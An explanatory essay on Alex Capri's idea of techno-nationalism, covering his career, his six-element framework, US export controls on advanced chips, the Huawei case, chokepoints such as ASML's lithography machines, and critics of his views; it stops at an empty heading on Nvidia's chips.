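# Alex Capri on techno-nationalism and the geopolitics of AI chips

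## Capri's career and the origins of the work

Alex Capri is a former customs specialist and trade consultant who writes about techno-nationalism, which links a nation's technological strength to its security, economic strength and social stability. He lectures at the Business School of the National University of Singapore (NUS) and is a research fellow at the Hinrich Foundation, a philanthropic organisation in Asia that promotes global trade. His main subject is the contest between the United States and China over advanced semiconductors, the chips that run telephones, weapons and the data centres where companies train artificial intelligence (AI). Capri set out his views in a series of reports for the Foundation from 2020 onwards and in a 2024 book, *Techno-Nationalism: How It's Reshaping Trade, Geopolitics and Society*.

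### From US Customs to Singapore

Capri began his career in the US government, where he spent ten years as an international trade specialist, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Alexander Capri*. Fredrik Erixon names two employers, the Treasury Department and the Customs Service, in *Episode 112* of the podcast of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank on trade. Customs was part of the Treasury until 2003, so these may be the same job. Capri worked for Customs in Los Angeles. Customs specialists decide how a product is legally classified, where it comes from, what duty is owed and whether it may cross the border. Consultants do the same work for companies.

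Capri moved to Hong Kong in 2003 with PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), although short biographies tend to place all of Capri's consulting years in Asia at KPMG. The dated CV in Coursalytics' *Alex Capri*, an entry in a directory of executive courses, lists Capri as head of KPMG's trade and customs practice in the western United States from 1999 to 2003, a PwC director in Asia from 2003, and a KPMG partner and head of its Asian trade and customs practice from 2007. The Singapore Semiconductor Industry Association's biography also lists a PwC directorship, and the Hinrich Foundation's *Alex Capri* gives the same dates for the KPMG partnership, 2007 to 2012. Capri then spent two years with KPMG in the American Southwest before starting at NUS in 2015.

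Capri's title at NUS varies across web pages: lecturer, senior fellow, visiting senior fellow and, on another Hinrich Foundation page, "professor of practice". NUS Business School's *Faculty Directory* is the best guide because it is the school's own listing, and it lists him as an adjunct senior lecturer in Analytics & Operations. His department is more relevant to his work on chips than his rank. He has taught supply chain management and global operations there, and in his writing on chips he likewise asks who supplies what to whom and who could cut off the supply.

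Capri's other affiliations bear on how to read his work. Erixon lists a fellowship at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a board seat at Purdue University's Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, and work advising corporate boards on techno-nationalism. *Alex Capri*, an author's note from the Swiss business school IMD, adds an advisory post at the consultancy BowerGroupAsia. The Krach Institute is named after Keith Krach, who as a State Department official ran the Clean Network, an American campaign in 2020 to get Chinese technology out of other countries' telecoms and data networks. Capri's *Techno-nationalism and diplomacy* (2020) opens with that campaign and treats it as a model case of techno-nationalism. The Hinrich Foundation's stated purpose, by contrast, is to increase trade. Capri's conclusions would be hard to guess from his sponsors alone, although a consultant who advises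 boards on geopolitical risk has some interest in that risk being large.

### What Capri took from China

Capri reached Hong Kong two years after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), when foreign companies were moving production to the mainland on a large scale. Firms like PwC and KPMG advised them on getting goods, parts and equipment across borders. In the book's introduction, Capri describes going from an "avowed internationalist" to a "practical realist" because of what he saw.

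Many people in Western governments and boardrooms held the internationalist view at the time. They expected trade to bind China to its customers, make conflict less likely and perhaps open up its politics. *Techno-nationalism* (2025), an Asian Century Institute essay that summarises the book, describes what went wrong. Companies moved manufacturing to China to cut costs, and much of their know-how went with it. China built on that know-how through licensing, heavy research spending, protection for favoured firms such as the telecoms company Huawei, and theft of intellectual property. Market access was not reciprocal, as restrictions held back American firms such as Facebook and Amazon while Alibaba and Tencent grew large at home. Chinese leaders saw the financial crisis of 2008–09 as a sign of American weakness and a time to stop hiding their ambitions. Capri ran KPMG's regional practice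 throughout that crisis.

The lesson for a practical realist is that companies can each make sensible decisions and together hand a rival state an industry. Capri was well placed to see this happen, but only from the companies' side. A consultant to multinationals hears more about joint ventures in which clients had to share their designs than about what Chinese engineers worked out for themselves. The clients also did very well. In *Semiconductors at the heart of the US-China tech war*, Capri (2020) acknowledged the "massive economic gains" that China's market gave American and other foreign chip companies, and treated the clash between those gains and national security as the source of the new protectionism.

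In the introduction, Capri also estimates that US$6 trillion flowed into China, and that the total transfer comes to at least US$10 trillion once one counts technology that companies gave up under pressure and intellectual property that others stole from them. The *World Investment Report 2024*, from the United Nations' trade and development body, UNCTAD, gives a figure lower than US$6 trillion. It put the stock of foreign direct investment in China at roughly US$3.7 trillion at the end of 2023. That figure leaves out money that investors have since withdrawn, as well as loans and most purchases of shares, so a broader count might reach US$6 trillion. However, much of the official total arrives through Hong Kong, and part of that is money that originally came from the mainland.

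The remaining US$4 trillion can't be checked against official figures, because there is no routine reporting of stolen trade secrets. The best-known American estimate came in 2017 from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private body, which put the yearly cost to the US economy of theft by all countries, not only China, at between US$225 billion and US$600 billion. Over ten years, that comes to between US$2.25 trillion and US$6 trillion. Capri's US$4 trillion falls within that range, but so would many other figures, and a loss to an American firm need not equal a gain to a Chinese one. The US$10 trillion total is best read as an indication of scale. Capri's argument depends only on the transfer having been very large, which few people dispute.

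### Licences, lists and the making of a chip

Export controls connect Capri's customs background to the politics of technology. An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and know-how. An exporter checks whether a product is on the list, then considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies, and officials from Commerce and other departments approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. For some buyers and destinations, officials must start from a presumption of refusal.

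Most of these items are dual-use, meaning companies designed them for commercial purposes but armed forces could use them too. Capri pointed out in the diplomacy paper that dual-use items include most of the technologies that future industries depend on. A rule about weapons can therefore end up applying to a large part of the economy, even if its stated purpose stays the same.

The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Sellers need a licence to send an organisation the items specified in its entry, which often covers everything subject to US export rules. Those rules can also apply to goods made outside the United States if they contain enough American content or if the factory relies on American technology or machinery. Washington placed Huawei on the list in May 2019. Capri wrote in October 2020 that the listing had "effectively crippled" the company, and that Huawei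 would be unable to service its existing 5G contracts once it had used up its emergency stock of chips. That forecast was wrong, and five years later the Asian Century Institute was still calling Huawei a "global powerhouse".

Chips suit this kind of control because no country makes the best ones alone. The work on an AI chip runs roughly as follows.

- **Design.** A company such as Nvidia, in California, lays out the circuits of the processor using specialised software. Nvidia owns no chip factory.
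- **Fabrication.** A contract manufacturer, above all TSMC in Taiwan, builds the circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers.
- **Packaging.** TSMC or a specialist firm cuts up the wafer, mounts each processor next to stacks of fast memory, most of them from South Korea, and wires the pieces together so that they behave as one component.

Lithography is the hardest part of fabrication. The factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer of the circuit onto it. Chemicals then wash away part of the film, and the factory etches the exposed material underneath. It repeats this for dozens of layers, each aligned with the last to within a few billionths of a metre. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines, and manufacturers rely on extreme ultraviolet light for the most advanced chips. Only ASML, in the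 Netherlands, sells machines that use it. A step with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can deny it to others. In ECIPE's *Techno-Nationalism* (2025), the transcript of Erixon's interview, Capri named the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as the places that control the most advanced chips, and said this gives them "disproportionate power".

### From a Forbes column to a book

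Capri's writing on the subject starts with "Techno-Nationalism: What Is It And How Will It Change Global Commerce?", an article published in Forbes on 20 December 2019. The Foundation published the semiconductor report four weeks later, on 17 January 2020, two days after Washington and Beijing signed the "phase one" agreement that paused their tariff war. Capri thought the agreement benign and said that a second phase would have to deal with state subsidies and intellectual property, but no second phase followed. In the report, he explained why a trade specialist should care about chips. Worldwide sales of semiconductors and related technology passed US$468 billion in 2018, and China spent more on importing them than on importing oil.

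Three more papers appeared in 2020. In June, *Strategic Technology Decoupling from China* (Capri, 2020) described the rivalry as a new "cold war" despite continuing extensive trade, and argued that the pandemic had sped up a separation of supply chains that began with the tariff disputes of 2018. The paper was partly a planning document for companies. Capri's summary for the Hinrich Foundation mentions scenarios for Chinese retaliation and for the "de-Americanization" of supply chains, in which firms design American parts out of their products so that American rules no longer apply. The next paper dealt with the race to innovate. The Foundation's outline of it lists a case study of SEMATECH, a consortium through which the US government and American chip companies pooled research from the late 1980s.

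The diplomacy paper, published on 2 October 2020, has held up least well of Capri's papers. He expected the United States and the European Union to set aside their quarrels over tariffs, defence costs and technology rules and work together against Chinese mercantilism. In June 2025 he told Erixon he was surprised that the Trump administration, unlike the Biden administration, had made no effort to build alliances around strategic technologies. He still expected transatlantic ties to hold in the long run.

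Capri returned to chips in two reports in June 2021. The first, on 15 June, dealt with whether chip manufacturing could return to America, and the second, a week later, with China's attempt to catch up. His later subjects were more varied. Chuin Wei Yap, his commissioning editor at the Hinrich Foundation from July 2022, lists papers on data, satellites, data centres, undersea cables, China's technology policy and the AI arms race. Most of these subjects reappear as chapters of the book. The Foundation's *Techno-Nationalism* (2024), an invitation to the book's launch, says that the book draws largely on research the Foundation commissioned.

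*Techno-Nationalism* came out in September 2024, although Capri's biography in October 2020 had said it was due in 2021. An old bookseller's listing gives 26 May 2022 and 352 pages, and a later Foundation profile gives May 2024. Wiley's page dates the first edition to September 2024, the American bookseller Porchlight lists the hardcover for 23 September, and an e-book listing gives 4 October for the electronic edition. Some sources give December 2024, but the Foundation was already advertising the book as available before its Singapore launch on 7 November. Library catalogues and journals that date it to 2025 are describing the same edition. By the time it was published, the book had grown to 544 pages, and the American chip subsidies and much stricter chip controls of 2022 were already in place.

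Capri's *Techno-nationalism* has 29 chapters in four parts, according to a library record. Part I lays out a six-element framework and soon turns to export controls and three chapters on semiconductors. Part II covers what Capri calls power-multipliers, technologies that add to a state's strength in all areas: AI, quantum computing, hypersonic missiles, undersea cables, satellites and drones. Part III deals with climate, electric vehicles and food, and Part IV with universities, finance, India and diplomacy. Chips reappear in the later parts, in a chapter on electric vehicles and another on "chip schools". AI has one chapter to itself. These proportions reflect Capri's priorities fairly well, since he treats AI largely as something that chips make possible.

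Most of the response to the book has come from people who work on trade policy. Erixon called it "a great book" and a scholarly work rather than a policy handbook. Scott Miller and William Reinsch covered it in *Techno-Nationalism with Alex Capri*, an episode of their trade podcast at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The Asian Century Institute's essay adopts almost all of Capri's framework and adds complaints about President Trump's cuts to research funding. Robert Huggins reviewed the book in the academic journal *Regional Studies* (2025). In his podcast interview with Capri, Erixon mostly asked him to explain the book. He came closest to an objection at the end, when he raised the worry that techno-nationalist measures will slow growth, push governments into risky investments and cost countries access to markets. Capri replied that the old criticisms of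 industrial policy, that it distorts markets and never works, "need to be reconsidered". He conceded that governments will have to pay subsidies and that some of the ventures they back will fail.

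## What Capri means by techno-nationalism

In his January 2020 semiconductor report, Capri called techno-nationalism "a new strain of mercantilist thought" that ties innovation directly to a nation's prosperity, social stability and national security policies. Mercantilism, a doctrine common among European governments from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, held that a state grows strong by selling more abroad than it buys. Under Capri's definition, the justification for government intervention in markets is protection against "opportunistic or hostile" states and other actors.

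Over the next five years Capri kept the three links but referred to mercantilism less. In October 2020 he wrote of "mercantilist-like behavior", and a year later, in a webinar summarised in the Hinrich Foundation's *The weaponization of global value chains* (2021), he spoke of "a kind of mercantilist mindset". The publisher's blurb for his forthcoming book, catalogued by the Egyptian Center for Economic Studies in June 2022, left mercantilism out of its definition of techno-nationalism, although it still described the world as reverting to "neo-mercantilism". By February 2025, in *Alex Capri Interview*, Capri (2025) was describing techno-nationalism as "the linkage of a country's technology prowess through its major institutions" with its national security, economic strength and social stability. Mercantilism now appears only in the name of one of the six elements described below.

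The newer wording is tidier but conveys less. A government can adopt or reject mercantilist thought, and a critic can call it wrong, but technology and national strength are linked to some degree whatever a government believes. Capri gave a better version in *Decoding the Techno-Economic Power Struggle, With Alex Capri*, a 2025 podcast from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. He said that governments "perceive" technological prowess as critical to defence, the economy and, increasingly, social stability, and he cited social media and "information wars" as the reason for including social stability. This version leaves room for argument because perceptions can be mistaken.

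### An older word and its neighbours

The term "techno-nationalism" is more than thirty years older than Capri's reports. Robert Reich, a political economist who later became US labour secretary, published "The Rise of Techno-Nationalism" in *The Atlantic* in May 1987, soon after a row over the Japanese company Fujitsu's US$200 million offer for Fairchild Semiconductor, the ailing chip company from which much of Silicon Valley descended. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987), Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige attacked the sale as a threat to national security, and Fujitsu withdrew five days later. Japanese companies' share of the market for one important type of memory chip had risen from 5% to 90% in four years. Officials also worried that the National Security Agency's supercomputers would depend on Fujitsu for vital parts. Washington had already accepted a foreign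 owner for Fairchild, the French-controlled Schlumberger.

Much of the connection Capri draws between technology, the economy and security was already familiar. Moon and Yeon, in *Clashes of techno-statecraft* (2024), describe a group of Berkeley researchers who argued in the 1980s that high-tech industry is the basis of both economic and military security. The group wanted an active industrial policy like Japan's, which the Reagan and Bush administrations declined to adopt. Capri's definition mainly adds social stability. The word "techno-nationalism" had also come back into fashion before his Forbes article of December 2019. The World Economic Forum published *The rise of techno-nationalism* (2019) that July, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) published an essay on the "technonational world" in November.

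Techno-nationalism is easy to confuse with mercantilism and industrial policy. Mercantilists want to sell more, whereas export controls give up sales. Capri noted in January 2020 that growing numbers of American security officials thought the level of a nation's commercial technology mattered more than trade deficits or tariffs. Industrial policy is state support for chosen industries, and it doesn't require a foreign rival, since a government may only want jobs. *Techno-Nationalism vs. the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Manning, 2019) uses "techno-nationalism" to mean industrial policy that aims at self-sufficiency and favours national champions. Capri's usage is broader because it also covers denying technology to others.

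Techno-globalism is the opposite belief, that technology erodes national borders. In *Nations*, a chapter of a history of technology, Edgerton (2008) points out that enthusiasts have said this first about the steamship, then the aeroplane, the radio and the internet. In *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism* (2007), Edgerton uses both terms for ideologies, not for policies or facts, whereas Capri uses "techno-nationalism" for the policies as well.

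Moon and Yeon coined "techno-statecraft" for a government's skill in managing technology for national ends. It covers promoting new technology, protecting or acquiring critical technology, setting technical standards, and using technology as a tool of foreign policy. They reserve "techno-nationalism" for the pursuit of one country's interests alone, while techno-statecraft can involve allies. Capri counts alliances as part of techno-nationalism, so his concept is closer to their techno-statecraft.

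### The six elements

Capri first covered most of the six elements separately, in his 2020 reports. By the October 2021 webinar, he was presenting them together as a framework.

Supply-chain weaponisation is a state's use of export controls, sanctions and investment screening to deny strategic technology to others. Officials block foreign takeovers at home and increasingly examine where their own companies invest abroad. In the ECIPE interview, Capri extended the idea from goods to data and to people "with particular skills or nationalities". In January 2020 he stressed that an export control is not a ban and that American agencies grant most of the licences companies request. He attributes much of the harm to uncertainty, because a long-standing supplier may suddenly have to stop delivering.

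That uncertainty explains why Capri calls strategic decoupling, the separation of supply chains for critical technologies, "a direct result" of weaponisation. A buyer who fears being refused supplies looks for another source. De-risking is a milder response, in which the buyer adds suppliers but keeps the old one. The search for new sources leads to reshoring and ring-fencing, as companies bring new production home, move it nearby or confine it to trusted countries.

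Many of these new sites would lose money without state support. Capri's example is the processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In the February 2025 interview, he told the US-ASEAN Business Council that bringing it back to North America would take decades and would not be profitable without public money. He calls this kind of aggressive state funding "innovation mercantilism", a term he credits to ITIF's president Rob Atkinson. It aims to lead in chosen technologies as well as replace lost suppliers. No country can secure the whole chip supply chain by itself, so governments also need tech diplomacy, which means building alliances with other governments and with firms. In 2020 Capri described it as working through "enticements, partnerships, and concessions", and through threats.

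Capri's hybrid cold war is a lasting rivalry in which cyber intrusion, espionage and disinformation go on while companies keep trading. It is a condition rather than a policy, because a government can't repeal mutual suspicion the way it can repeal a licensing rule. But the term also covers deliberate acts, since somebody has to order each cyber attack. Capri called this element "existential" in the ITIF interview, but left it out when he listed the elements for the Business Council. In the framework, it supplies a motive, because officials in this climate start to see an ordinary sale as a risk.

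Capri explicitly says only that weaponisation leads to decoupling and that the two together lead to reshoring. The later links come from his examples. The sequence can also start elsewhere; in his January 2020 report, he describes the 2018 American export-control law as a response to Beijing's chip funding, so in that case innovation mercantilism comes before weaponisation. The elements make more sense as a cycle that a country can enter at any point.

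### The technology feedback loop

Capri's framework is based on what he calls the "technology feedback loop", in which defence institutions, universities, government and private firms strengthen one another. A government pays for research that is too risky for private investors, universities do the science and train the engineers, and firms turn the results into products. The armed forces buy early versions, and the income and experience from those sales support the next round of research. Manning gives the standard American example, the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, whose semiconductor funding he credits with helping to create Silicon Valley. Fairchild still made 35% to 45% of its sales to defence contractors when Fujitsu tried to buy it.

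Capri's book also covers earlier cases, including British cotton. Spinning machines were hard to get right, and City Journal, an American magazine, describes patents from the 1730s and two failed mills in the 1740s before Richard Arkwright succeeded with a water-powered frame. To protect the lead that followed, Britain had by 1774 made it a crime to export textile machinery or for textile mechanics to emigrate, according to *Who was Samuel Slater?* (2025). Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire mill, left anyway in 1789 and rebuilt Arkwright's machinery from memory in Rhode Island. Other textile workers also emigrated. *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures*, a study of how the technology reached America, quotes an English clothier who visited a New York mill in 1794 and found a dozen or more workmen from Manchester, along with improved versions of Arkwright's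 machines.

The British textile case is a weak illustration of the loop, since Arkwright needed neither a university nor a war ministry. It illustrates weaponisation much better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* argues that the British saw textiles as a pillar of economic and even military power and had little choice but to protect them. The protection failed because people carried the know-how abroad in their heads, which helps to explain why modern controls cover engineers as well as equipment.

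### Huawei through the framework

The American campaign against Huawei in 2019 and 2020 shows all six elements, though some only faintly. Weaponisation began in May 2019, when the United States added Huawei to its Entity List. A year later the Commerce Department extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying the company in September 2020. The controls also hurt American suppliers, among which Capri named Broadcom, Qualcomm, Intel and Nvidia.

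Decoupling followed in both directions. Huawei looked for parts without American content, and in July 2020 Britain told its telecoms operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. Australia was an exception to this sequence. It had kept Huawei out of 5G because of its own security fears in August 2018, nine months before the Entity List decision.

The Clean Network programme was large-scale ring-fencing that, according to Capri, extended to mobile apps and undersea cables. Reshoring played a smaller part, although TSMC announced a factory in Arizona on the same day in May 2020 that Commerce tightened the Huawei rule. There is little evidence of innovation mercantilism on the American side. The United States had no large maker of 5G network equipment, and Congress did not fund chip subsidies until 2022. By 2019, according to official figures, China had already put about US$29 billion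 into its national chip fund.

By October 2020, thirty countries had joined the Clean Network, according to the State Department, and Britain was proposing an alliance of ten democracies to develop an alternative to Huawei. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, visited five European countries that August, and Capri linked four of the visits to Huawei. In his account, Wang wanted chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and wanted France, Italy and Germany to keep their networks open to the company. In September China launched its own data-security initiative, which Capri read as an attempt to stop other countries from joining the Clean Network.

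All this took place in the murky setting that Capri calls a hybrid cold war. American officials warned that Huawei could spy for Beijing, while documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown the National Security Agency breaking into Huawei's servers. The Commerce Department kept licensing some sales to the company. Capri's framework is a good guide to what to examine in a case like this, but it doesn't rank its elements by importance. The rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC almost certainly did more damage than thirty signatures, and even that damage did not last, as Huawei's Mate 60 phone showed in 2023.

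### Objections

Capri's checklist for techno-nationalism might be broad enough to fit any case. He told the Business Council that "every country, everywhere" is susceptible to it, and his book applies the idea to food and finance as well as chips. Others define the term more narrowly. Li, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Techno-nationalism and cross-border acquisitions in an age of geopolitical rivalry*, confine it to the use of technology policy for geopolitical advantage. New America, a Washington think tank, treats it as a framework for American foreign policy built around competition with China. That definition is specific enough to criticise, and New America's report argues that the framework led to harmful or partial policies on TikTok and Chinese surveillance systems.

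Capri has not answered this objection directly, but his interviews suggest a possible reply. He leaves out everyday goods such as food and cheap electronics, where "nobody really cares that much" who makes them. This suggests that a policy is techno-nationalist if a government restricts or redirects a technology because a rival might gain from it. By that definition, a battery factory subsidy meant to create jobs would not be techno-nationalist unless it came with a ban on Chinese suppliers. Some of the book's wider subjects would also qualify only in part.

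Edgerton's history challenges the economic link, because countries that invent a lot don't generally grow faster. Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research, and the Soviet Union had the world's largest research workforce but contributed little that was new to modern industry. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, so growth depends far more on using inventions than on making them. The best reply, again a reconstruction, is that Italy could buy what it did not invent, but a country facing export controls can't count on doing so. Edgerton's evidence is therefore weakest for the few technologies that governments now withhold.

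Yadong Luo, a professor of international business at the University of Miami, argues in *Illusions of techno-nationalism* (2022) that techno-nationalism rests on a realist picture of the world as a zero-sum contest between states. In his view, that picture leaves out how far technologies depend on one another, how countries' resources complement each other, and how much rivals gain by working together. Reinert's *Open Innovation versus Techno-Nationalism* describes an example of such gains, a joint venture in which two competing electronics firms developed several generations of LCD panels and both gained market share. Multinational companies bear much of the cost when governments obstruct such cooperation, and Luo's paper is largely about how they can limit the damage.

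Capri accepts much of this. He told ECIPE that the world economy is "deeply interdependent" and that markets left alone would find the cheapest location for each step of production. But he says markets leave out security and resilience, which governments then have to add. One could also argue in his defense that firms in allied countries can still cooperate, so only cooperation with the rival is lost. With China that loss is large, and neither Capri nor Luo quantifies the security gained in return. Luo's case is stronger where controls are broad and the target can find substitutes, while Capri's is stronger where a chokepoint is narrow and hard to copy.

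Capri's most contentious historical claim is that China began decoupling first. In the ITIF interview, he said that China had practised "preemptive decoupling" for decades by protecting local industries and demanding technology from foreign investors. China's barriers to American internet companies predate Washington's restrictions on Huawei by years, which supports his claim. Manning put Amazon's share of Chinese online retail at 1.3%. *Made in China 2025*, a 2015 industrial plan, set a target of producing 70% of core parts and materials at home by 2025. Even Luo, in the University of Miami's *Techno-nationalism trend fuels global disorder* (2024), called the American turn to techno-nationalism "in large part" a reaction to China's own.

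In chips, however, the break came from Washington. Capri's January 2020 report described a China that depended "almost entirely" on foreign companies for its integrated circuits. Beijing wanted to end that dependence but had not managed it. Demanding technology from foreign investors also fits poorly with decoupling, since it requires them to invest in China first. And some of China's drive for self-reliance was a reaction to American pressure, to which Moon and Yeon partly trace the choice of priority technologies in its 2021–25 plan. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *A long march to high tech self reliance would hold back China*, written during Trump's first term, found the two countries in a "curiously symmetrical position", with hard-liners in each afraid that the other would use trade as a weapon. American hard-liners could point to Chinese threats over rare earths and to a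 temporary ban on Australian coal after Australia shut out Huawei.

"Selective closure" fits the evidence better than "decoupling". China kept foreigners out of markets that its own companies could fill, and kept buying what those companies could not yet make. Capri might reply that China's intentions matter more than its import figures, and that it stayed open only as long as it needed to learn. He has not put it quite that way, and the argument would be hard to test, because buying foreign chips and refusing them would both count as decoupling.

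## Advanced chips and US export controls

Capri argues that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment give Washington lasting leverage over Beijing. Although he has never set out his reasoning in steps, it rests on three claims. A few countries aligned with the United States control stages of advanced chipmaking that nobody else can perform, China can't replace them soon, and the countries that control them can act together. Capri built most of this case in three reports, one from January 2020 and two from June 2021, which also contain some of the best reasons to doubt that the leverage will last.

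### The chokepoints in 2020 and 2021

In January 2020 Chinese companies supplied less than 5% of the world's chips, according to Capri. Factories in China made about 16% of the chips the country needed, and foreign companies accounted for roughly half of that output. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space. TSMC was already selling 7-nanometre chips. Capri described SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, as stuck at 28 nanometres, though it had begun making 14-nanometre chips a few months earlier. He thought SMIC would need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost about US$150 million each, to make the most advanced chips. The Dutch government, under American pressure, was holding up the export licence.

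Capri (2021) wrote in *China's microchip ambitions* that American companies and officials had "iron-clad control" over the chokepoints. Cadence and Synopsys sold the software for designing chips, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA dominated the manufacturing equipment. A newcomer would need more than 50 types of specialised equipment and 150 special materials, and money can't quickly replace the decades of trial and error behind them. Beijing had assigned Chinese "mirror" companies to foreign suppliers, such as AMEC for Lam Research. Even so, Chinese manufacturers accounted for only 6% of chip sales in China in 2020, and Capri thought the official target of 70% self-sufficiency by 2025, which China did miss, might be decades away. Memory was the exception, because the state-backed company YMTC was mass-producing up-to-date flash memory and could undercut its foreign rivals.

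US chip companies also depended on China. Qualcomm earned more than 60% of its revenue there in early 2018, and Micron more than half. Broadcom cut its 2019 sales forecast by US$2 billion, citing the Huawei ban and general uncertainty. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so export controls that lose them Chinese customers also reduce the lead that Washington wants to protect. Capri compared the contest to a horse race and asked whether a government should make its own horse faster or slow down the other one. The Silicon Valley executives he interviewed wanted help to run faster, but he expected Washington to do both.

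### Workarounds and "de-Americanization"

Part of the 2020 report is close to practical advice on avoiding the controls lawfully. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product needed an American licence only if controlled American parts exceeded a set share of its value, either 10% or 25%. Capri gave the example of a British underwater listening device worth US$950 with a US$250 American chip inside. The chip makes up 26.3% of the value, so a sale to Russia needs a licence. If the chip's price falls to US$200 and the device's rises to US$1,000, the share drops to 20% and the sale no longer needs a licence, even though the device is just as useful to a navy.

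Another way around the export controls was official guidance known as the second incorporation rule. Under this rule, a foreign laptop containing an American processor is exempt from the controls if the processor was first built into a foreign circuit board that is a product in its own right. Huawei told its suppliers to use this rule.

The Commerce Department ended such manoeuvres for Huawei in August 2020 by tightening the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign chips made with American tools. The value of the American technology no longer mattered. The change covered only Huawei and its affiliates, although Capri (2021) wrote in *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors* that it effectively cut off any company on the Entity List. Huawei still had time to press TSMC for 2 million extra 7-nanometre chips for its network base stations.

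Companies also moved their supply chains away from the United States, a slower response that was harder to stop. Huawei bought about US$11 billion of American chips in 2018, and by late 2019 it claimed to have replaced all the American technology in its P30 phone. Samsung sold Huawei more chips as American suppliers sold it fewer. Capri warned that a supplier who loses a customer this way is unlikely to win the business back. He also noted that American satellite makers had moved key parts of their supply chains abroad in the 1980s and 1990s to avoid export controls.

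Each time the US uses its leverage, it therefore gives customers a reason to escape it. By June 2021 Capri was calling weaponisation "less effective over the long-term" and wrote that reshoring and ring-fencing had to accompany it. His argument implies that weaponisation gives Washington a head start, which it has to use before it runs out.

### Taiwan's factories and America's

The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, and a factory cost at least 30% more to build and run there than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Capri wrote that US$50 billion in subsidies over five years would raise the share only to about 15%. He was still hopeful, because TSMC had announced a US$12 billion factory in Arizona, and Intel and Samsung planned to spend a combined US$37 billion. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, doubted that the United States had enough skilled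 workers. Capri's optimism has held up fairly well. The Arizona factory is producing advanced chips, and in March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment there to US$165 billion, although it still introduces each new generation in Taiwan.

Taiwanese companies do more than 60% of the world's contract chipmaking. Some observers believe this gives the island a "silicon shield", because neither China nor the United States would risk a war that destroyed the factories. Capri called the shield a myth, but his reasons vary in strength. One is that rising tension could lead to a conflict nobody intended, which is a real objection to any theory of deterrence. He also cited drought and power cuts, which are good reasons to build factories elsewhere but have no bearing on whether the shield would deter Beijing. If the shield works, reshoring will weaken it, because the rest of the world would have less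 to lose. Whether or not it works, the most valuable chokepoint in the American system is within range of Chinese missiles.

### A lead of 10 to 15 years

In February 2025 Capri told the US-ASEAN Business Council that the United States and friendly countries such as the Netherlands and Japan "probably" had a 10-to-15-year lead in the supply chains for the most advanced chips. He didn't explain how he arrived at the figure. He said the lead would last until somebody else learned to build the critical machinery, tools and chemicals, or found another way to make advanced chips on a large scale. He added that a genuine breakthrough by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek would also reduce American leverage.

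If the lead means the gap between finished products, 10 to 15 years looks too long. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale in August 2023, and the Canadian firm TechInsights took it apart and found a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC had used older machines and exposed the same layer several times to draw finer lines, which is slower and spoils more chips. TSMC had reached 7 nanometres in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind.

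Capri was talking about whole supply chains, however, and SMIC's machines came largely from ASML and other foreign suppliers. A better test is whether China can build the machines itself. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It generated the light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for that was 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial production, so even if China makes a working chip by 2030, large-scale production could take several more years. The lower end of Capri's range is still plausible, but the upper end now looks unlikely.

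Semafor, citing *The New York Times*, reported in May 2026 that Chinese technology companies were using more homegrown chips. This suggests that the controls have not stopped Chinese AI development, but it is weak evidence of the chips' quality, because a company that can't count on buying Nvidia's chips will settle for slower ones.

### Allies and rare earths

The Biden administration imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, without its allies. CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, pointed out that the controls could not work for long without matching commitments from Japan and the Netherlands, because companies there make essential equipment. Both governments introduced their own controls in 2023.

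Capri wrote in 2021 that the American chip programme could not succeed without alliances, but that even friends would pursue their own interests, as South Korea was doing with its plan to build the world's largest chip supply chain by 2030. He later complained to Erixon that the second Trump administration was neglecting the alliances on which his argument depends.

Washington can compel some cooperation. It did not need Taiwan's consent to stop TSMC's sales to Huawei through the foreign direct product rule. But compulsion works only where a foreign company relies on American technology, and it gives that company the same incentive Huawei had to replace that technology. Neglecting allies probably reduces how long American leverage lasts, without ending it immediately.

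China also has a chokepoint, since it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production within weeks. That October, Beijing announced its own de minimis rule, which would have covered foreign-made goods with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. Weeks later it suspended the rule, and Washington suspended a new measure that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies.

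By Capri's estimates, China's chokepoint in rare earths could last longer than the American one in chips, since he expected rare-earth processing to take decades to return to North America. That comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because companies elsewhere know how to refine rare earths but find it dirty and unprofitable. Subsidies can therefore solve more of that problem than they can in lithography. Until they do, Washington has to weigh each new chip control against what Beijing might withhold in return.

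### Nvidia's chips

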